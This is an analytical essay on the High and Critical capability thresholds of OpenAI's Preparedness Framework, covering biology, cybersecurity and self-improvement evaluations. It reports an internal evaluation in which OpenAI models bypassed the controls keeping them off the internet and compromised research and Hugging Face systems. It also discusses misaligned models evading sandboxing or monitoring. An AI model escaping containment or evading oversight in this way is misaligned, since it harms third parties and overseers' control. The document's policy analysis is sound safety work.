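# High and Critical capability thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework

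## What is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and what do its capability thresholds decide?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding how much protection a new AI model needs before anyone may use it and, in the most serious cases, before OpenAI may continue developing it. OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December 2023. *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it on 15 April 2025 and was the first revision, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*.

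The policy uses capability thresholds to determine which protections a model needs. A threshold is a concrete description of something a model could do, or help a person do, that would meaningfully raise the risk of a disaster. The 2025 framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area of danger. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it with security controls during development and have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying it. At Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

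Security controls protect the model from theft or tampering. Safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, keep a capable model from doing harm. Under the framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI can proceed, a standard the company does not quantify.

The 2023 framework had four levels, from low to critical, and its own rule for when development could continue. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" in 2025 because it had not used them in its preparedness work. It first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that threshold for cybersecurity.

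### Why the duties follow capability

A developer could instead take the same precautions with every model, or base them on the computing power used in training, as some laws do. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, the company notes that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Computing power is an unreliable guide to danger. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before, so a model may become more dangerous with little extra computing power.

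Capability is worth tracking because a model too weak to do something dangerous is safe whatever its user intends. OpenAI said that up to April 2025, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, even without safeguards. Once a model can do the dangerous thing, safety depends on the company's protections. These take time to build. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI cited security hardening as an example of work that needs adequate lead time, and committed to forecasting capabilities as well as testing for them.

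OpenAI credits METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, with first proposing this approach. Under these "Responsible Scaling Policies", a developer promises specific protections at specific levels of capability. Several developers now have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features they share, including commitments to halt development if a worrying capability arrives before the protections for it, and an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities. The testing matters because a commitment tied to a threshold is worth little if the tests fail to detect that a model has crossed it.

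The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy, and OpenAI can rewrite it. When OpenAI published its legal-compliance document, it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would develop the framework further to cover safeguards across training and deployment.

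### Severe harm and the areas OpenAI tracks

Under the 2025 framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 framework used the same financial figure but described the human toll only as severe harm to or death of "many individuals".

The bar for severe harm is very high. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses a far lower legal bar, which covers a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. A cyberattack that cost its victims $5 billion would meet the legal bar but fall well short of severe harm. OpenAI set the bar for severe harm high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms through other policies. "This is not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI,"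 OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios.

OpenAI applies High and Critical thresholds in three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories:

- Biological and chemical capability: speeding up and widening access to biological and chemical research, including help with laboratory work. The fear is that it lowers the barriers to making and using weapons.
- Cybersecurity: helping to build tools and carry out operations for the defence of computer systems or for attacks on them.
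- AI self-improvement: speeding up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Here the danger is indirect. Progress might outrun the people who are supposed to keep it under control.

An area qualifies for this list if its risk meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar framework from Meta.

1. Plausible. Someone can trace a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
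2. Measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe. A credible account of the threat ends in harm on the scale just defined.
4. Net new. Nobody can bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources (OpenAI suggests those of 2021) but without frontier AI. Scale, cost and the kind of attacker all count. A well-funded state laboratory may long have been able to make a known pathogen, but if a model let someone with only basic training do it, that would be new.
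5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or cannot escape it because no feasible remedy exists.

Of the five criteria, only measurability concerns the state of the science rather than the danger itself, and it can keep a grave risk off the list. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological threats in 2023 but moved them in 2025 to a second list, the Research Categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also moved two forms of autonomy there, a model's ability to carry out long plans without human direction and its ability to survive and copy itself, saying that its accounts of those threats were not yet mature enough. Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI commits to studying them, and some findings can add to its requirements for a model that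 has crossed a threshold in another category.

OpenAI also tracked persuasion in 2023 but later removed it from the framework. The company judged that the risks of persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions.

### Development, internal deployment and external deployment

The difference between High and Critical depends on what stage a model has reached. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI defined development as the activities that enhance the technology, and deployment as the ways of releasing it "for external impact". Training a model or testing an unfinished version is therefore development, while opening the model to customers is deployment.

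Those two definitions leave out the large and growing use of AI models by the developer's own staff. The 2025 framework partly fills this gap. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It also covers agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) that the company deploys only internally, if they are significant and substantially extend the frontier of capability.

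By November 2026, OpenAI was describing a model's life in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each has its own heading in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes all three. During research, the company trains and tests a model in isolated computing environments with no internet connection. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work outside that isolation, for instance through a staff version of ChatGPT, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. External deployment makes the model available to individuals and organisations outside the company. Models undergo a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

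A duty that applies during development covers even models OpenAI never intends to sell, while one that begins at deployment lets the company keep training a dangerous model as long as it doesn't release it. An incident in July 2026 illustrates the case for the earlier duty. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, 日本時事新聞 reported, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model with no planned release, so a rule that applied only before external deployment would not have covered it.

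### Misuse and misalignment

OpenAI distinguishes two main ways a capability could lead to severe harm. The first is misuse, in which a malicious user gets the model's help, for example to debug the making of a biological weapon or to automate attacks. The second is misalignment, in which the model causes harm by acting autonomously in ways its developers and users do not want. OpenAI also plans for a related case, in which an adversary has subverted the model.

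The same capability can increase the risk of both malicious use and harmful actions the model takes unprompted, but the safeguards differ. Against malicious users, a developer can train the model to refuse, monitor for suspicious requests, or limit access to trusted customers. Checking a customer's identity doesn't stop a model from going beyond its task unprompted. For that risk, OpenAI relies on evidence that the model reliably follows human values and instructions, oversight that catches harmful actions before they do damage, and limits on what the model can access. Addressing one risk doesn't guarantee addressing the other, since a model that does exactly what its user asks may be very useful to a criminal.

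An outsider usually needs access to a model to misuse it, whether through a product or theft, but a misaligned model can cause harm whenever it is running and has the means to act. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI therefore applies the misalignment pathway to internal development as well as external deployment. OpenAI treats security controls separately because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run it where OpenAI can't monitor it.

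### From evaluation to decision

Before deployment, OpenAI runs scalable evaluations on every model within the framework's scope. These are automated tests on tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include practical tasks such as troubleshooting a laboratory process.

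The testers try to measure the most the model can do. They run it at its highest settings with the best supporting software available, and they use a version that almost never refuses, because a refusal would hide an ability that an attacker might extract. OpenAI still treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

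The results go into a Capabilities Report, which replaced the Preparedness Scorecard. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the report. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes SAG as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or probing by human experts. Test scores alone don't settle the decision, because the group weighs all the available evidence, including how far it can trust the tests. Two careful reviewers could therefore interpret the same scores differently.

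The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were the first launched under the 2025 framework. OpenAI reported that the SAG reviewed their evaluations and found that neither model reached High in any Tracked Category. After such a finding, the SAG may recommend no further action.

A model that has crossed a threshold needs a Safeguards Report. Staff use the report to identify the ways the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm and match each with the safeguards and security controls meant to block it. They give evidence of how well those measures work, estimate the remaining risk, and note the limitations of their information. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI commits to starting work on the safeguards before any formal determination.

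The SAG then judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, taking into account the dangers that other companies' models already pose. It may recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. This process starts with a proposed deployment, but if a model might pose a severe risk while still in training, OpenAI commits to selecting a suitable checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) and applying the framework to it.

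The SAG makes recommendations, but the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

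## What separates a High capability from a Critical one in principle?

When OpenAI announced the two levels in April 2025, it said a High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways". In more technical terms, the framework defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical ones as those that bring a real chance of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". A vector is a route to harm, such as a terrorist group growing a known pathogen.

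The announcement uses "could" for both levels, but the framework's wording is slightly different. It requires a High capability to increase a risk significantly, while a Critical one need only present a meaningful risk of opening a new route, so OpenAI doesn't have to show that the new route would work. The framework's change log repeats both definitions and adds "under the relevant threat model". A threat model is OpenAI's account of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and the SAG approves it. Whether a route counts as new therefore depends partly on what OpenAI treats as already possible in that model.

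The 2025 definitions all separate High from Critical by the kind of danger, whereas the 2023 framework separated them by degree. The 2023 framework used what OpenAI called a gradation scale, from "low", for a risk that was not yet a significant problem, to "critical", for "the maximal level of concern". Under the 2025 definitions, a model that only makes familiar attacks easier can be far above the High threshold without being Critical.

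One change to the biology thresholds fits this distinction. In 2023, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, because it would "maximally extend accessibility". OpenAI removed that condition in 2025, so wider access to a known biological weapon now counts as High, no matter how many people gain access.

### Whether scale can change the level

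Suppose a model cuts the cost of a familiar kind of cyberattack from $1 million to $1,000. Attackers could already carry out this kind of attack, so the capability is High under the general definitions. OpenAI justifies its High cybersecurity threshold similarly, saying that automation could increase the volume of existing attacks enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. There is no ceiling on how much harm a High capability can do, so the two levels are a poor guide to how much harm to expect. A thousandfold fall in cost might cause more damage than a new technique that few people could use, and it would still call only for the High protections.

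A new kind of attack that does little damage falls outside both levels, because Critical requires severe harm and High requires an increase in an existing risk. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model that enabled an expert to develop a novel chemical or biological threat was High even if the threat was weak, since a weak one is "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats", against which defences such as vaccines would be much weaker or nonexistent. The 2025 High threshold for biology covers only known threats, so a weak novel threat no longer triggers anything by itself. The SAG may, at its discretion, order a deep dive on a model that seems to be nearing Critical.

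The idea that Critical capabilities differ in kind from High ones is hardest to apply to a known pathogen that a model makes with no human involved. OpenAI counts this as Critical. The threshold covers a model that, once someone connects it to laboratory equipment, can complete the whole process for a "regulated or novel" biological threat. Regulated agents are already known, and the illness they cause has precedent. The new element is production without skilled people. In 2023 OpenAI justified this part of the threshold by the "unprecedented and massive scale" of attacks that automation would allow. The 2025 framework keeps the condition but drops that explanation, and the risk it lists beside the threshold concerns only novel agents.

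Scale also separates High from Critical in AI self-improvement, where one of the two Critical tests is a rate of progress. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks would emerge faster than its oversight practices could handle. Both cases could fit the principle that greater scale creates a new kind of danger once it overwhelms whatever kept the old danger in check, whether that was a shortage of trained biologists or the pace at which overseers can work. But OpenAI doesn't apply this principle to cybersecurity, where it keeps automation that upsets the balance between attackers and defenders at High. The specific thresholds settle such cases, because the general definitions can't do so alone.

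Astra raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which disclosed that Astra might be Critical, opens with attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale", which describes a difference of degree. On 1 September OpenAI described a model that could find unknown flaws and "develop ways to exploit them". Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) changed the wording to "new ways to exploit them".

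Yet human specialists were finding unknown flaws and writing exploits for them long before AI could, and the 2023 framework mentions markets where people trade exploits. Astra is new in that it does this work across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which closely matches the specific cybersecurity threshold. Under the general definition, the argument that this is unprecedented depends on automation, as it does for the known pathogen.

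### New outcomes by existing routes

The definition of High seems to conflict with the "net new" criterion for tracking a risk. That criterion requires an outcome that could not be achieved before frontier AI, but High capabilities increase risks that already exist.

OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be "net new" can be consistent with its definition of High capabilities as those that increase existing routes to severe harm, because the requirement applies to the outcome. OpenAI counts the scale, the attacker and the cost as part of the outcome, so a novice who makes a known pathogen with a model's help reaches a new outcome by an existing route. A Critical capability would also create a new route to severe harm.

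This reading makes the criterion easy to meet, because the more precisely someone describes an outcome, the easier it is to call it new. If an attack becomes 10% cheaper, for example, then strictly speaking nobody could have carried it out at that price before. "Net new" therefore excludes little by itself, and most exclusions come from the requirement of severe harm and, at the High level, from the word "significantly".

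The suggested baseline for "net new" is 2021, so a danger still counts as new after frontier AI makes it common. The general definition of Critical, however, has no baseline date. Now that Astra exists, a later model with the same abilities would have a ready precedent, and someone reading the definition literally could argue that it was only High. The specific thresholds avoid this problem because they describe what a model can do and make no exception for abilities that earlier models already had.

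### Why lack of precedent might justify earlier safeguards

When a danger is familiar, a developer can learn from experience how people misuse its models and which protections fail. OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but says new risks may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Learning about such harms by trial and error is dangerous when the first error could kill thousands of people.

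Society is also likely to have fewer defences of its own against new threats. In biology, OpenAI cites "few available societal safeguards" as part of the danger of a novel agent, and it considers novel cyber operations the most serious kind because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Public health services and security teams prepare for threats they know about, so the developer's safeguards may provide most of the protection against a new one.

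Both arguments support stronger safeguards, but they don't fully explain why the safeguards should start during development, since a company could respond to either by not releasing the model. The case for starting earlier depends on the danger posed by an unreleased model, which could be stolen or escape. The shortage of experience and defences would make either event worse. OpenAI says its approach to Critical capabilities must withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, as well as the model's own misalignment.

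This danger also exists below the Critical level. According to OpenAI, Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, so models without a Critical designation could already do damage from inside an internal evaluation. The 2025 framework partly covers this danger in its High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI notes there that a model able to act autonomously for long periods and bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. It therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of such a model. A danger's novelty is a reasonable guide to how little anyone knows about it, but a weaker guide to whether it can arise before release.

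Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that even safeguards during development could come too late, so mitigations and pauses should start before a model reaches Critical. This follows from OpenAI's own reasoning, since a model that is dangerous during training is dangerous from the moment it gains the capability, which may be some time before anyone measures it. OpenAI partly agrees, as it also calls for additional safeguards during the development of models that it forecasts will reach Critical.

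Mowshowitz also objects that the framework assumes people can list the risks in advance and match each with a safeguard. He expects this assumption to fail against a system that knows more than its overseers. The objection applies most strongly to Critical, the level for routes to harm with no ready precedent. Because a tracked risk must be plausible and measurable, the thresholds cover only new routes that somebody has already imagined.

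In its 2023 framework, OpenAI gave "unknown unknowns" their own row on a sample scorecard and promised to keep searching for them. The 2025 framework has no such row, although OpenAI still plans to revise its categories as it learns more. The larger loss is the standing duty to search. That duty is more practical than a threshold, because it is hard to see how a company could set one for an attack that nobody has thought of.

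### The removal of Low and Medium

Until 2025, OpenAI's scale also had Low and Medium levels for less dangerous models. In 2023, a model was Low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and Medium if it gave experts meaningfully better help. In cybersecurity, a model was Medium if it raised attackers' productivity on key tasks past a set threshold, for example by more than halving the time those tasks took.

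OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because its preparedness work had not used them, which is nearly right. No special duty began when a model moved from Low to Medium. Medium did serve as the highest risk score, after safety measures, at which OpenAI could deploy a model, but that rule needed only the boundary between Medium and High, which survives as the High threshold. OpenAI also stopped rerunning its capability tests on models with safeguards in place to see whether the score had come down. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard directly, so it no longer needs a Medium score as a target.

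Mowshowitz objects to losing the lower levels because the scale helped people think. He grants that those levels might look useless, since any model OpenAI built would be at least Low, any decent one was by then at least Medium, and everyone agreed that Medium models were fine to release. But he treated the scale as running from 0, for no danger, to 4, for Critical, and had used it to place GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, at perhaps 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion. Outsiders could disagree with such numbers, ask how dangerous Medium was, and watch a model's position change. OpenAI argued similarly in 2023 that monitoring gradations would help it "get in front of escalating threats".

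The revised framework no longer rates models Medium. OpenAI gave that rating to o1, a reasoning model it released before the revision, for biological and chemical risks. Under the new framework, it found that neither o3 nor o4-mini had reached High. That finding determines which rules apply, but it doesn't show how close the models came. OpenAI still publishes test results with its major releases, and anyone with the expertise can follow the trend in those. The old labels were also cruder than they looked, since OpenAI itself called its estimates of the levels from Medium upwards speculative. Even so, a rough label that the public can follow has some value, and OpenAI could have kept it with little effort.

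Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) judge the removal of the two levels more severely in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, where they grade the framework's provisions by how strongly they push OpenAI towards an action. They conclude that the removal "encourages" the deployment of Medium capabilities without additional safeguards, and they cite o1 as a model that OpenAI deployed at Medium. But the 2023 rule already allowed deployment at Medium, and OpenAI released o1 under that rule, so the revision removed the label without changing what OpenAI was permitted to deploy.

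The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), has since brought back a level below High. It sorts capabilities into three tiers. In cybersecurity and biology, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the wording of High and Critical. Tier 1 roughly combines the old Low and Medium levels, ranging from help no better than public sources to minor assistance for experts. Since OpenAI can describe this tier for regulators, it could presumably do so in the Preparedness Framework too. But Tier 1 is too broad to replace the old scale, because a model could go from harmless to nearly High without leaving it.

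Events in 2026 suggest that the more serious gap is between High and Critical. In February OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and about seven months later, on 1 September, it designated Astra Critical. There was no named level between the two to show that a model was getting close to Critical. Mowshowitz's decimals might have helped, because they can separate a model at 3.2 from one at 3.8. The 2023 framework had only four labels, and Low and Medium would not have helped because both are below High.

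## Where does the line fall in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity?

OpenAI turns the general definitions of High and Critical into specific thresholds for each area it tracks. Biology and chemistry share one pair of thresholds, and cybersecurity has another. OpenAI reworded all four in 2025, which moved some models to a different level. The table paraphrases both versions. In the cybersecurity rows, a zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, and a hardened target is a system that its owners have made difficult to attack.

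| Threshold | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives people with basic training in a relevant field enough extra help to create a threat. | The model gives novices enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create known threats. |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or enables anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the full cycle of making a regulated or novel threat with no human involved. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full cycle of making a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved. |
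| Cybersecurity, High | Without human intervention, the model develops proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carries out such operations from start to finish once someone supplies a detailed strategy. | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws, or by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. |
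| Cybersecurity, Critical | Without human intervention, the model develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels "across all software projects", or, given only a high-level goal, devises and carries out novel attack strategies against hardened targets. | The same, except that the exploits need to work only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". |

OpenAI lists none of these rewordings in the change log at the end of the 2025 framework, and Mowshowitz warns that the log is incomplete. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still using the 2025 wording when it judged Astra in September 2026, while already preparing another version of the framework.

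### Helping a novice make a known threat

Under the 2025 framework, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. The 2023 version gave a similar example, someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI is concerned that terrorists and other non-state groups would attack more often with existing types of weapons.

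"Counterfactual" means that the model's help counts only if the novice could not have managed without it. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This comparison is demanding because a model that only saves a week of searching adds nothing the other novice couldn't eventually find. The help must also be enough for the novice to succeed, so a model that explains nine of ten steps but leaves the novice stuck on the last is below High.

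The 2021 date is the main improvement. In 2023 OpenAI required "meaningfully improved assistance" but gave no date for the comparison, and the tools people already have change every year. Suppose that by 2027 free chatbots could take a novice through the whole process. A new model with the same ability would add nothing to the tools of 2027 and so might not be rated High, though it clearly would be if compared with the tools of 2021. On this point the 2025 threshold is clearer and, as models spread, easier to reach.

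OpenAI doesn't say how many novices must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that the definition could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that is the difference between 100 people and a million. If 5% of novices in a trial completed the work with the model and 1% without it, the model would have multiplied their success rate by five while 95% still failed, and the definition doesn't settle whether that is "meaningful". Since a single successful attack could kill many people, a cautious reader would set the required share low.

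The 2025 framework raised the High threshold for models that help experts. A model that helps them develop a weak novel threat now falls below High. A model that helps them create known threats also falls below High, as it did in 2023, when it was rated Medium.

### New threats and production without people

OpenAI kept the first Critical condition for biology almost word for word. A model meets it if it enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous" novel threat. OpenAI's example is a new agent comparable to those in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class, which OpenAI describes as combining high mortality with ease of transmission. Because the user is already an expert, the condition depends on whether the threat is new and how dangerous it would be.

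The example sets a very high standard. OpenAI justifies the condition by the prospect of millions of deaths, but its definition of severe harm starts at thousands. A novel agent that could kill 5,000 people would meet the general meaning of Critical, a new route to severe harm, but might not be comparable to the agents in OpenAI's example. A model that helped an expert develop such an agent would have been at least High in 2023, but could fall below both thresholds under the 2025 wording. Because the comparison is only an example, the SAG could still decide that the agent was dangerous enough to count, but it wouldn't have to.

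The 2023 framework rated a model High if it could guide someone with an introductory biology course to create a known threat, and Critical if it could guide anyone, even someone with no scientific education. OpenAI has since removed the condition about "anyone", so both capabilities are now High. This is the clearest case of a higher bar for Critical, and the capability it affects could put known weapons within reach of far more people.

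A model meets the other surviving condition if, given the right equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish by itself, whether the agent is new or already regulated. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, OpenAI explains that such automation could let someone test many more candidate threats. This reason fits novel agents better than regulated ones, since someone who wants a known agent has less need to search among candidates.

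OpenAI narrowed this condition too. In 2023 it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the 2025 text mentions only biological ones. Taken literally, the new text means that a model that produced a regulated chemical weapon entirely by itself would no longer meet the condition. It would almost certainly be High, because a system that can do all the work could presumably help a novice do it. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, which may follow from its view that biological threats are potentially more severe. For the same reason, OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses their results as indicators for chemistry too. A model much stronger in chemistry than in biology could therefore be more dangerous than those tests suggest.

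Mowshowitz considers the biological and chemical thresholds "strengthened" and says the definitions now make more sense. The second claim is easier to accept, because the new definitions divide the subject more neatly, with known threats mostly at High and new ones at Critical. The fixed baseline does strengthen the High threshold, but OpenAI achieved the neater division partly by dropping two conditions that would have caught dangerous models, and it added no new conditions.

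### GPT-5.6 and the biology thresholds

The GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in biology and chemistry, but the evidence puts them close to the threshold.

OpenAI supposes that a novice's main obstacles include laboratory skill, especially the practical know-how that people rarely write down. It therefore runs four tests of whether a model can answer questions about laboratory problems as well as experts can. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may be High. Sol scored 55.5% on 350 virology questions, well above the threshold of 31%, which is roughly the score that only one in five experts beats. It scored 48.0% on a test built from unpublished laboratory procedures, where the threshold was 36.4%. Terra reached 84.1% on a multiple-choice test of practical know-how, just above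 the threshold of 80%, after OpenAI counted refusals as correct to avoid underestimating it. All three models fell short of the 54% threshold on the remaining test, where Sol did best with 43.5%. That test covers commonly published procedures, which one might expect a model to know better than unpublished ones.

Passing three of four tests doesn't prove that a model is High, because some evaluations can help rule out a capability without showing that a model has reached the threshold, as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains. These tests measure whether a model has expert knowledge, but High is defined by whether a novice can do an expert's work with the model's help. A novice may not know which question to ask or may not notice that something has gone wrong. OpenAI therefore called its decision on GPT-5.6 precautionary and said that studies of people working in real laboratories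 might change it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested early versions of Sol for OpenAI. It concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with limited computational experience, but had important weaknesses in judgement and communication. Help for experts counts towards the High threshold only as a sign of what the model might do for novices, and towards the Critical threshold only if it enables experts to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. A model can therefore become much more useful to experts without changing level.

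GPT-5.6 was further from Critical. OpenAI ran three tests of biological design, a skill it considers an important bottleneck in developing a novel pathogen, and the models passed none. In one test, Sol's predictions had a correlation of 0.529 with laboratory measurements, below the indicative threshold of 0.600 and almost the same as the 0.528 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI based its indicative thresholds for the other two tests partly on a survey of 20 independent experts.

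All three tests concern design, so none is dedicated to the automation condition. Completing the full cycle for a regulated agent would not require a model to design anything new, so in principle a model could fail all three tests and still be Critical. OpenAI also relies on expert probing and outside evaluations, which might reveal the ability to complete that cycle.

### Reasonably hardened targets and operationally relevant flaws

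In cybersecurity, a model reaches the 2025 High threshold if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, such as the shortage of skilled people to carry them out. OpenAI gives two examples of how a model could do this: it could find and exploit "operationally relevant" flaws automatically, or it could automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. The framework does not define "reasonably hardened" or "operationally relevant".

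"Reasonably hardened" presumably describes an organisation whose security is competent but not among the best. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, suggest where the boundary might lie. According to OpenAI, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already had access and someone had directed it to attack. Weak security here meant no active defences and little monitoring, so few people would call such a network reasonably hardened. Another simulated network, which had antivirus software on every machine and outdated protocols switched off, fits the phrase better. Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts on that network but never completed the attack.

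"Operationally relevant" separates flaws that an attacker could use in a real operation from ordinary bugs. Many flaws only make a program crash. In its vulnerability tests, OpenAI treats a crash as a lead and looks for reproducible proof that an attacker could gain something from the flaw. The flaws need not be difficult to find. One of OpenAI's two tests for High measures how consistently a model can exploit vulnerabilities in real web applications that its security experts consider relatively straightforward.

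Consistency matters because a model that succeeds once by luck doesn't remove a bottleneck. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the High wording for its middle tier and adds that the model provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Its examples include running long, stealthy campaigns or short, aggressive ones, and operating consistently enough to increase the damage or avoid discovery. They also include some technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws, so a model can devise something new and still be only High.

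The 2023 version of High was harder to reach because it required "high-value exploits" against hardened targets, such as an attack that works on an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. Such exploits are scarce, but attackers could already buy weaker flaws cheaply, so OpenAI reasoned that a model able to find only the weaker ones would not relieve any real bottleneck. Under the 2025 wording, the same model might be High if it could find and use those flaws automatically in thousands of places, because OpenAI now counts the volume of existing attacks as part of the danger.

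Mowshowitz calls the cybersecurity thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged", which seems only partly right. Both versions address bottlenecks, but the 2025 targets are easier and the flaws no longer have to be rare, so a less capable model can qualify. The 2025 version may be slightly stricter in one respect, because it requires "exploitation", whereas in 2023 a proof of concept, which only demonstrates that an exploit works, was enough.

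AI Lab Watch finds the new High threshold vague and objects to its dependence on automation, since AI might greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work. The threshold could still cover this case, because OpenAI introduces its two forms of automation with the word "including". A model that let ten people do the work of a thousand would remove a bottleneck even if those ten still made every decision. However, OpenAI's explanation of the risk refers to "significantly automating" attacks, so the SAG could read the threshold as requiring automation, as AI Lab Watch does.

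### From all software to many critical systems

One of the two ways a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity is by developing working zero-day exploits without human intervention. The 2023 version of the framework required these exploits to work across all software projects, which nobody could confirm by testing because there are too many projects to try. Strictly speaking, a single program that the model couldn't exploit would also have kept it below Critical.

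In 2025 OpenAI replaced this with "many hardened real-world critical systems". Any model that could break all software could also break many hardened systems, but the reverse isn't true, so the new threshold is lower. It also focuses on the systems whose failure would do the most damage. But OpenAI kept part of the old explanation, which still describes the danger as exploits "for all software".

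The replacement wording is easier to test but still imprecise. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", or whether "critical" covers only infrastructure such as power grids or also software that many people depend on. The company seems to take the broader view, since the expert-led tests it cited for Astra involved a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. "All severity levels" also needs interpretation, and most naturally means that the model must be capable of the most serious exploits as well as the minor ones.

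A model also meets the Critical threshold if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI kept this condition from the 2023 framework. It goes beyond the High threshold because the targets are better defended and the model must work out a new strategy itself. Under the 2023 definition of High, a person could supply a detailed strategy for the model to follow. In the 2025 definition, OpenAI doesn't specify who plans the operation, so a model that can only follow a plan could still be High.

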